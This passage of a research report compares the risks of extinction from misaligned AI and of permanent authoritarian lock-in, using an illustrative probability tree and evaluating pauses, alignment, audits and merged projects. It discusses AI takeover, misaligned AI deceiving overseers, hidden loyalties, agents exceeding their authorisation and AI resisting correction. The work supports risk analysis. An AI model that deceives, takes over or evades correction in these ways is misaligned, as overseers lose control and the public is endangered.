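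Mixing different people's answers also makes the result lower. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps a 20% chance and a pessimist gives each 95%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives almost zero for the optimist and about 74% for the pessimist, an average of about 37%. Choosing between them at random for every step gives an average of 3.6%, because hardly any draw consists entirely of the pessimist's answers. Mixing makes sense if each person's answers at different steps have unrelated reasons behind them, but a general belief about AI probably influences them all. When a critic raised this problem, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own answers, which raised the ordinary average from 9.6% to about 17.3%.

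The same issue arises for lock-in. Suppose each of the three inputs that reversed the ranking in the illustrative tree is equally likely to have its original value or its higher one. If they vary independently, the average probability of lock-in is 3.5%, and lock-in is more likely than extinction in only one of the eight combinations. If one underlying fact determines all three, such as how large a lead the first country with superhuman AI would have, the average is 4.6%, and lock-in is more likely in half the cases. Extinction is more likely on average in both versions, at 4.8%, but a forecaster should be much less confident of the ranking in the second.

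### Why the ratio may be steadier than the probabilities

Some of the uncertainty affects both probabilities in the same way, so it partly cancels when the forecaster divides one by the other. The following table shows the effect of changing one input of the tree at a time.

| Change to the tree | Extinction | Lock-in | Extinction ÷ lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 1.1% | 4.2 |
| Superhuman AI has a 40% chance | 2.4% | 0.6% | 3.9 |
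| Superhuman AI has a 95% chance | 5.7% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Misalignment has a 15% chance | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.7 |
| Misalignment has a 50% chance | 8.0% | 0.8% | 9.8 |

The forecaster can be very unsure whether superhuman AI will arrive and still be fairly sure of the ratio between the two probabilities. But uncertainty about misalignment makes the ratio less certain than either probability, because a higher chance of misalignment raises one and lowers the other. Research on how likely AI is to be misaligned would therefore do more to help rank the two risks than research on when AI will arrive, at least in a tree like this one.

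A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which presented Carlsmith's work, gives another reason to look at ratios. Some people are generally more optimistic than others, which makes their absolute estimates hard to compare but affects relative levels of risk less. Here too, the difference cancels only partly. If an optimist halved the chance of every bad step in the tree, extinction would become eight times less likely, at 0.6%. Lock-in would fall even further, to about 0.09%, because it requires more bad steps. The ratio would rise from 4.2 to about 7, still a much smaller change than in either probability.

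According to the entrants in Open Philanthropy's contest, the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, including Soares and Thorstad, gave probabilities that differed by a factor of about a million, even though they all used the same framework. An average of such numbers depends almost entirely on the highest ones. The reviewers were assessing an argument about power-seeking AI, so their probabilities don't show whether they would also disagree about how likely extinction is compared with lock-in. To find out, we would need to ask each person for both probabilities and compute each person's ratio before averaging.

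### What surveys ask

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) computes ratios in this way, though for a different pair of events. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. For each respondent, it divided the risk of such a catastrophe from AI by the risk from all causes. The median ratio among experts was about two thirds if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and about 30% if progress is slow.

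The absolute probabilities also depended heavily on the pace of progress:

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress means AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress means it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Some forecasters doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill as many as 10% of people, because they expected earlier incidents to lead to protective rules.

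The closest question about authoritarian rule concerned the world's ten largest economies. China and Russia already count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay roughly the same.

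The questions behind the 25% and the 10% have different horizons, 2040 and 2100, and neither is about the final outcome, so the two figures don't show that tyranny is the greater danger. The 25% includes countries that may later return to democracy, and the 10% includes catastrophes that most people might survive. The Forecasting Research Institute reports no forecast of extinction or lock-in from this survey.

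Forecasts of lock-in are scarce, and those from 80,000 Hours, Clare and Caplan each come from one person or organisation rather than a survey. A large panel could at least improve individual inputs to the tree. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* asks experts how concentrated they expect the most advanced AI capabilities to be by 2035. Their answers would help estimate whether a small group could control superhuman AI, but two or three companies can dominate an industry without any of them having AI that obeys one person.

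### Starting from similar events

Some forecasters prefer to start with a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question, and adjust from there. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several reference classes for superhuman AGI. Its estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and how he combined the data, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%.

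One of Freitas-Groff's classes is the arrival of humans among other animals. Many large animals died out soon after people reached their habitats, and he estimates, averaging across different measures, that about 7% of species go extinct because of a newly intelligent one. Another class is threats such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons, for which the highest estimate of the risk of human extinction was about 0.06%. He notes that AI might be more dangerous than these threats because it can act deliberately.

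He also looked at earlier inventions that seemed threatening. None has caused human extinction, but that doesn't make the probability zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical starting assumption that treats the observer as having already seen half a catastrophe and half a safe outcome. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is:

P(extinction) = 0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

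The answer is about 6% with seven such inventions and about 0.6% with eighty. The result depends on whether one counts nuclear weapons as a single invention or counts each type separately, so even a method based on history requires considerable judgement.

AI's likely share of power was much higher than the risk of extinction. Based on his reference classes, AGI might control 5% to 60% of the resources humans now have, with averages of about 16% to 26%. These figures are shares of resources rather than probabilities of takeover, and he points out that AI could control resources in ways that benefit people. Still, the gap between the two results supports keeping takeover and extinction as separate steps in the tree.

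Critics often complain that this method turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a class that suits its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. Those most worried about AI, for instance, have to rely heavily on what humans did to other species. The reply works less well for lock-in, because past coups and autocracies provide a reference class only for the early steps.

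### Can unprecedented events have probabilities?

A more basic objection is that nobody can give a well-founded probability for something that has never happened and whose causes are disputed. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid that has never struck the Earth because they agree about gravity, and new observations move their estimates towards the same value. But researchers disagree about what would make AI dangerous, and much of the evidence is consistent with both sides' views.

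Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the problem precise:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the dangerous theory is true than if the safe one is. Suppose one researcher gives the dangerous theory a 20% chance and another gives it 1%. If both theories predict another year without a disaster equally well, the ratio is 1, and such a year shouldn't change either researcher's estimate. New evidence can even drive them further apart. When an AI finds thousands of security flaws in software, one may see a dangerous capability and the other a useful tool for defence.

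This is a good argument against treating any of the numbers in this field as measurements, but it doesn't show that they are meaningless. People who had never seen a large meteor strike a planet could still use physics to work out what a Moon-sized one would do. Many disputes about AI are likewise about things people can study, such as how training shapes a system's aims or how quickly armies buy new weapons. The objection is strongest for the last steps of each branch, where there is the least evidence.

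Researchers could make progress by agreeing in advance on how strongly certain events would count as evidence. For example, they might agree that an AI illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power on its own would be a hundred times more probable if the dangerous theory were true than if it were false. If this then happened, the researcher who began at 20% would move to about 96%, and the one who began at 1% would move to about 50%. They would still disagree, but both would take the danger seriously. For lock-in, a suitable event might be a major power giving one person direct control of most of its automated weapons.

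People who refuse to give probabilities still need them to decide how to divide a budget between the two risks. Anyone who divides it equally is assuming that the next dollar does about as much good against one risk as against the other, and that assumption is no better founded than an explicit estimate.

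## Finding what lowers each probability and what a reduction is worth

To decide how much to spend on preventing extinction and how much on preventing lock-in, a funder needs to know how far each available measure would lower the two probabilities. A measure that lowers one may raise the other. The decision also depends on how bad lock-in would be compared with extinction, which is a question about values as well as facts. For these reasons, extinction being four times as likely as lock-in wouldn't by itself justify spending four times as much on preventing it.

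### Halving a step and closing a route

Halving the probability of any step in a chain halves the result if the other steps stay the same. Carlsmith's 5.1% would fall to about 2.6% if the chance that alignment is hard fell from 40% to 20%. But lowering one probability may raise another. In the previous section's illustrative tree, misaligned AI has a 40% chance of taking over. Suppose better training halves the chance that superhuman AI is misaligned, but mainly by fixing the easy cases. Any AI that was still misaligned would be unusually good at deceiving people, and might have a 60% chance of taking over. The probability of extinction would then fall from 4.8% to 3.6% rather than to 2.4%.

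Closing one route to authoritarian rule removes at most that route's share of the risk. In an earlier invented example, an elected leader had a 4% chance of seizing power, somebody using military AI 3%, and an executive with a private force 2%, for a total of about 8.7% if the routes are independent. Making private forces impossible would lower the total to 6.9%, but only if the executive gives up. If he turns to the army's robots instead and raises the chance of a coup with military AI to 4%, the total is 7.8%, less than one percentage point below where it started.

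Blocking one person from seizing power can also help another do it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which makes a takeover harder for an executive but may make it easier for officials. If oversight cut the executive's chance from 2% to 1% and raised the elected leader's from 4% to 5%, the total chance would be 8.8%, slightly higher than before.

A measure works better if it targets something that every route requires. Suppose all three routes depend on powerful AI that will obey one person, and there is a 50% chance that such AI exists. Halving that chance halves the total probability, from 8.5% to 4.2%, and nobody can get around the measure by switching routes.

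### Three measures in the illustrative tree

The following table changes one input of the tree at a time. A pause lowers the chance of superhuman AI by 2070 from 80% to 40%. Better alignment lowers the chance that such AI is misaligned from 30% to 15%. Tighter limits on small groups lower the chance that one of them controls obedient AI and tries to seize power from 25% to 12.5%.

| Measure | Extinction | Seizure of power | Lock-in |
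|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Pause | 2.4% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Better alignment | 2.4% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Tighter limits on small groups | 4.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Reistad's 2026 draft claims that a pause would help less against tyranny than against extinction, because tyranny needs only weaker AI. In this tree, the claim holds for seizures of power, which occur in 7% of the futures with superhuman AI and 5% of those without it, so a pause makes little difference. But the claim hardly holds for lock-in. A pause nearly halves the probability of lock-in as well, because a regime that relies on weaker AI has only a 2% chance of becoming global and then permanent, compared with 20% for a regime with superhuman AI.

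Someone who shares Reistad's view of weaker AI would get a different result. Suppose that without superhuman AI, there is a 30% chance that someone seizes power, a 30% chance that the resulting regime becomes global, and a 50% chance that a global regime becomes permanent. Lock-in then has a probability of 2.0% without a pause and 3.3% with one. The pause makes lock-in more likely here because the chance of lock-in is 4.5% in futures without superhuman AI and only 1.4% in futures with it. Anyone asking whether a pause would reduce the risk of permanent tyranny should therefore estimate those two conditional probabilities first.

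Tighter limits on small groups leave the probability of extinction unchanged only because the tree includes no effect of those limits on alignment. An executive who has to explain his decisions to outsiders might also take fewer risks with misaligned AI, which would lower the probability of extinction too.

### What else a pause would change

The figures for a pause cover only what happens by the end of 2070. If a pause delayed superhuman AI from 2060 to 2080 and nothing else changed, it would mostly postpone the danger until after 2070. A pause lowers the total risk only if people use the extra time to make the later branches safer.

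*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, an essay from 2026, argues that a pause would give people time to work on many problems at once. Even if researchers solve alignment, AI could still enable coups, leave humans with less and less influence, or make today's moral mistakes permanent. Any one of these could ruin the future, so solving all but one isn't enough, and there may be little time to work through them separately. If a pause let people halve the probabilities of both misalignment and attempts by small groups, the probability of extinction in the tree would fall to 1.2% and that of lock-in to 0.4%. The essay concedes that a worldwide pause would be hard to achieve and that campaigning for one may not be the best use of people's effort.

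The timing of a pause also matters. One commenter on the essay favoured preparing for a pause but would wait to begin it until AI can greatly speed up work on these problems. Waiting would help alignment research, but the world would then spend years with AI just short of superhuman, which Reistad thinks is enough for a tyranny. A forecaster should therefore give seizures of power with weaker AI a higher probability under a late pause than under an early one.

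Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligent AI could reduce most other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it could increase them. On this view, a delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined. Suppose the other risks amount to 0.05% a year and superintelligent AI would remove them. A twenty-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk. That is less than the 2.4 points of extinction risk that a pause removes in the tree. But if somebody puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, halving it would remove only half a point, so on these numbers they should oppose the delay.

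*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists war and a "hardware overhang" as further complications. A hardware overhang is computing power that nobody is yet using fully. If companies kept making better chips during a pause in AI development, progress could be very sudden when the pause ended, leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes.

*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on the models they already had. The essay refers to models at the level of GPT-4. Researchers now have much more capable models, so a pause would harm alignment research less today, although some failures may appear only in even stronger systems.

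### Enforcement and surveillance

*AI pause will likely backfire* also argues that enforcing a pause would increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. An authority that can stop every large AI project in the world has a great deal of power and could exempt its own project. In the tree, a pause lowers the probabilities of extinction and lock-in by a combined 2.9 percentage points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a 2.9% chance that enforcement leads to permanent global tyranny would cancel the whole gain. A critic who expects effective enforcement to end in tyranny 30% of the time should oppose the pause, while someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% can almost ignore the risk.

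The risk that a treaty on AI leads to authoritarian rule depends heavily on who enforces it. A treaty that each government applies to its own chip factories and data centres creates no new ruler, but an international body with its own troops might become one. In 2025 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposed that countries first build an "off switch", a shared ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities. They might later use it to halt those activities globally until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without catastrophic risk. The proposal counts authoritarian lock-in as a catastrophic risk, so by its own standards an off switch controlled by one government would be a poor solution.

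The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a broader case for surveillance. Some future discovery, perhaps in synthetic biology, might let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with materials that anyone can get. Bostrom argues that civilisation could cope with such discoveries in general only if it had real-time surveillance of the whole world. He treats this as one reason for surveillance, and the reason is stronger the more likely such discoveries are. He also discusses the dangers of surveillance. Better vaccines or protective equipment might be enough for some of these threats, and a government that could watch everybody might use that power mainly to protect itself.

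Caplan, by contrast, estimates that lasting world totalitarianism is 250 times as likely under a single world government as in a world that keeps its present number of countries. If he is even roughly right, a world government would have to prevent an enormous amount of other risk to be worth having.

Monitoring AI is at first less intrusive than what Bostrom describes, because training the most advanced models takes huge data centres that inspectors can find without watching anybody's home. But if the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling by two-thirds each year, it will fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and work that once filled a data centre might fit in an office. A short pause could rely on inspecting large sites, but a long one would need either increasingly intrusive monitoring or limits on research into more efficient methods. The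 risk of tyranny from enforcement therefore probably grows with the length of the pause.

### Audits, transparency and information security

A misaligned AI and a person plotting a coup can exploit many of the same weaknesses. An audit for hidden aims might find a loyalty that an executive put into a model, or an aim that the model acquired by accident. Good information security makes it harder for an insider to alter a model secretly and for an AI to tamper with the training of its successors. 80,000 Hours also recommends requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they use them, and protecting employees who report wrongdoing.

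Suppose such measures lower the chance of misalignment from 30% to 25% and the chance that a small group attempts to seize power from 25% to 20%. In the tree, the probability of extinction falls from 4.8% to 4.0% and that of lock-in from 1.1% to 1.0%, even though AI is now more likely to be obedient. A programme that halved the chance of misalignment would not make lock-in more likely if it also lowered the chance of an attempt from 25% to about 21%. On these numbers, a modest improvement in oversight is enough to stop alignment work from raising the risk of lock-in.

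The measures can conflict. Auditors may need to examine a model's training data to find a hidden loyalty, but giving outsiders that much access also gives spies more opportunities. Strong security prolongs a company's lead by keeping rivals from stealing its best model, and a coup is easier when only a few people have access to the strongest AI.

Who appoints the overseers also matters. A commenter on Forethought's report on coups described a cynical scenario, as food for thought rather than a prediction, in which leaders put their own allies in charge of AI companies in the name of preventing coups. In that scenario, fear of a coup might even persuade leaders to speed up the race with China. Having several overseers would help if they are independent of each other. If a plotter had a 30% chance of controlling each of three independent auditors, the chance of controlling all three would be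 2.7%, but if one president appointed all three, it might still be close to 30%.

A leader who is gaining power could also abolish the safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors accept this but think safeguards would still lower the risk substantially. A leader acting alone cannot remove some safeguards, such as technical limits an AI company builds into the systems it supplies to the government. Safeguards could also deter leaders who would attempt a coup only if it looked easy.

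### Merging AI projects

Governments could reduce racing between AI companies by merging them, an idea that Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines in detail. Companies that fear losing to a competitor may neglect safety, and a single project would have no Western competitor. But the gain might be small, because teams inside the project could still race each other, and governments could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Competition also has some good effects, because companies examine their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

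The effect on the race with China is even less clear. Pooling Western computing power might give the United States a larger lead, which it could use to slow development in the dangerous period between human-level and superintelligent AI. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the American model, or blockade Taiwan to hold back American progress. An American project set up to beat China would also find it politically difficult to slow down during that period.

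Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no rivals with both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it, so hidden loyalties would be easier to install. The project could keep its best systems to itself, since no competitor would be selling better ones, and it would probably work very closely with the government. Forethought's best guess is that merging would be "probably net bad", but it stresses that this is very uncertain. It puts the probability of doom from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates, and says a higher estimate might change its answer.

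In the tree, whether a merger is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes AI development. Suppose it lowers the chance of misalignment from 30% to 24% but raises the chance that a small group attempts to seize power from 25% to 40%. Extinction risk then falls by about 1.0 percentage point and lock-in risk rises by 0.8, so merging is slightly better than not merging if both outcomes are equally bad. If misalignment falls only to 28%, extinction risk falls by 0.3 points and lock-in risk rises by 0.7, so merging is worse. The second case is closer to the view of Forethought, which thinks a merger wouldn't make AI development much safer.

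Forethought also thinks the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. A merged project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. But such rules would be easier to abandon than competition, because a project with enormous power might stop following them. If there were several projects, governments could limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would make a coup harder, but it would also increase the risk of misuse by spreading powerful models more widely.

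Another option is for governments to develop AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) looks at how desirable this would be and what the best feasible version might look like. A head of state would find it harder to take over a project that several governments control, if each of them can stop it. But the project would also be a single institution powerful enough to rule the world if somebody captured it.

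Concentrating power might reduce other dangers too. 80,000 Hours notes that if only one country had real power, great powers would no longer fight one another, and that a developer without rivals would have less reason to neglect safety. But it also points out that the transition could be dangerous, because countries that expected one of them to end up with all the power would have more reason to take risks or attack first. It considers it unclear whether concentrating power would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall.

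### AI that refuses to help with a coup

Developers could try to train AI that refuses to help anybody seize power. If this worked, it would be unusually effective, because every route to a coup requires obedient AI. But it is hard to decide what the AI should follow when it refuses its owner.

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that aligned superintelligent AI must either have fixed values or be corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators correct it and change its goals. If its values are fixed, the developers have to get every moral question right in advance. If it is corrigible, the first people who control it could use it to take over the world. Corrigibility therefore helps people fix a misaligned system but also makes an aligned one easier to misuse.

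A commenter called this a false choice because AI could refuse to help with power grabs and other terrible acts, yet allow changes to its values when a legitimate process with many participants approves them. It would then be corrigible to society but not to any small group. The reply was that the refusal would itself be a fixed value, and nobody knows how to specify it without unwanted consequences. It also cited work by Max Harms, who argues that narrowly missing full corrigibility should be less dangerous than narrowly missing the right values, because people could still correct the system.

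The AI would also have to recognise a legitimate process during a crisis, when courts, legislators and generals might disagree about who is in charge. An AI that misjudged this might refuse orders from a lawful government or help a usurper. The proposal is still better than having the AI obey one person, because a plotter would have to deceive the AI or capture a whole process instead of just giving an order.

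Another commenter thought that once alignment is solved, the remaining problems are political. On this view, a superintelligent AI aligned with you will prevent whatever you consider wrong, including coups, so what matters is who is in the room when developers switch it on. Someone replied that power-hungry people would almost certainly win the contest to be there. That prediction seems too strong, but it is a good reason not to rely on a benevolent winner.

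AI that refuses orders could also increase the risk of AI takeover if it resisted correction when its developers were right. Suppose such AI halves the chance that a small group controls it and tries to seize power, which lowers the probability of lock-in by 0.56 percentage points. If it also raised misaligned AI's chance of taking over from 40% to about 45%, the probability of extinction would rise by the same amount and cancel the benefit.

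### Adding up the effects on both outcomes

To compare measures that affect both risks, the funder has to decide how bad each outcome would be. The value of a measure is then:

Value = (fall in P(extinction) × badness of extinction) + (fall in P(lock-in) × badness of lock-in)

A rise in either probability counts as a negative fall. If extinction has a badness of 1 and lock-in a badness of b, the three measures in the tree have these values, in percentage points of extinction risk:

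| Measure | b = 0.1 | b = 1 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Better alignment | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Tighter limits on small groups | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The table doesn't include each measure's cost or chance of success, so the high values for a pause aren't enough to rank it first. Those values also leave out any risk from enforcing the pause.

Better alignment stops being a net gain when lock-in is ten times as bad as extinction. Halving misalignment lowers extinction by 2.4 points and raises lock-in by 0.24 points, so the two effects cancel when:

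2.4 = 0.24 × b, which gives b = 10

In the tree, misaligned AI leads to extinction 20% of the time, and obedient AI leads to lock-in 2% of the time. Dividing 20% by 2% gives the same result, 10, and this ratio stays the same whether a measure removes half of the misalignment or a tenth.

The threshold is much lower if obedient AI leads to lock-in more often. Under the pessimistic assumptions that reversed the ranking in the previous section, it does so 14.4% of the time, and better alignment is a net gain only if lock-in is less than about 1.4 times as bad as extinction. But these calculations leave out takeovers that some humans survive. Better alignment prevents those too, so if they are as bad as extinction, the original threshold doubles from 10 to 20.

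Better alignment and tighter limits on small groups are equally valuable when b is 3. If the two cost the same in this tree, a funder who thinks lock-in is somewhat worse than extinction should still prefer better alignment, but one who thinks it is five times worse should prefer the limits.

### How bad would lock-in be?

Extinction looks far worse to anyone who counts only deaths. *Stable totalitarianism* estimates that the worst crimes of twentieth-century totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people, perhaps over 100 million. A regime that killed 100 million people every century would need about 8,000 years to kill as many people as are alive today. But such regimes also forced many more people to live in terror, unable to speak freely. And someone who cares mainly about the distant future would count the loss of everything humanity could have achieved, which might be similar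 in both cases.

Much then depends on what life under the regime would be like. 80,000 Hours describes ways it might be tolerable. AI could make everybody rich if the rulers allowed it. Dictators repress people partly to protect their position, and a ruler who could never lose power would have less need for repression. But he might still be cruel out of spite or fanaticism. In the discussion of *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, one participant thought that rule by power-hungry people might be better than extinction but could also be worse, for instance if they decided to torture their enemies forever.

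Even a small chance of a very cruel regime can dominate the estimate of how bad lock-in would be. If there is a 90% chance that lock-in would be half as bad as extinction and a 10% chance that it would be thirty times as bad, then on average it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.45, times as bad. In the tree, that is just above the level at which tighter limits on small groups become more valuable than better alignment, even though lock-in would most likely be less bad than extinction.

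### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a human using AI to take over the world would be worse than AI itself taking over. He presents the piece as a rough research note and gives several arguments against his view.

Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans, and people still benefit from bad behaviour when nobody sees it. Developers can monitor an AI much more closely during training and reward it only for behaving well. He considers today's models kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. But a human or an AI that seizes the world isn't average, so the comparison has to be between the humans and AIs that would seize it.

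An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 90% of possible AI systems are kind and 10% are callous, while 70% of possible human rulers are kind and 30% are callous. In both groups, a kind member has a 1% chance of seizing power and a callous member has a 20% chance. About 69% of the AI systems that seize power would then be callous, compared with about 90% of the humans. But if kind AI systems had only a 0.1% chance of seizing power, the callous share among AI systems that seize power would rise to about 96%, and a human ruler would be the better prospect.

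The disagreement therefore depends partly on what an AI takeover would imply about the AI's values. A takeover means that developers failed to make the AI cooperative and willing to accept correction. They may well have failed to give it good values too, which would be a reason to prefer human rule. Davidson thinks the two failures could be partly separate, because an AI might seek power to pursue aims that people would mostly approve of. He also doubts that its aims would be completely alien to us, since it would learn about the world through many of the concepts that people use.

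He also thinks the humans who seize power would be more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some might be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for AI. He thinks a human could also make disastrous mistakes that a very intelligent AI would avoid, for instance in dealing with threats, although a human who followed an AI's advice might avoid them too.

His main worry about his own argument is that future AI may not resemble today's chatbots. Developers increasingly train models on tasks such as programming, where an automated system scores the result. Such training rewards persistence and efficiency rather than kindness, and an AI that had mostly learned to finish tasks might fill the future with things nobody values. The recent cases of AI agents exceeding their authorisation make this concern more serious than it was when he wrote.

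When *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* appeared on LessWrong, one commenter recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also warned readers not to overlook the "might" in the title. The case for preferring a human ruler is that we know roughly what humans enjoy and care about, such as friendship, love and games, so even a selfish ruler would probably preserve some of it. An AI's values could lie anywhere in a much wider range.

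We can't take the value of b directly from Davidson's conclusion, because he compares two kinds of takeover rather than lock-in and extinction. An AI that has let every human die is probably worse than the average AI that takes over, because an AI that cared about people even slightly might have spared them. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think extinction is worse than lock-in. To think lock-in is worse, they would have to believe either that human rule would be horrific or that an AI could create something very valuable after everyone had died.

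### The effect of neglect

Davidson has also argued that preventing coups would deserve much more work even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people are working on it. The first people to study a problem usually find the easiest improvements. If each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same fraction of it, the benefit of the next dollar is proportional to:

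probability × badness ÷ money already spent

In the tree, lock-in is about 24% as likely as extinction. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the next dollar does more good against lock-in as long as spending to prevent lock-in is less than 24% of spending to prevent extinction. If lock-in is a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to 2.4%. Davidson's case is easier to make for the broader risks he had in mind. In this tree, a seizure of power is about two thirds as likely as an AI takeover, so if it is a tenth as bad, the threshold is about 7%.

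In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on extreme concentration of power through AI, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. With so little work done, nobody knows yet what works, so the assumption about doubling is a guess. Some of the work could do harm, because publicity might give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble to seize power first. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It also points out that a would-be dictator can learn less from better audits and transparency rules than from a detailed account of how to stage a coup.
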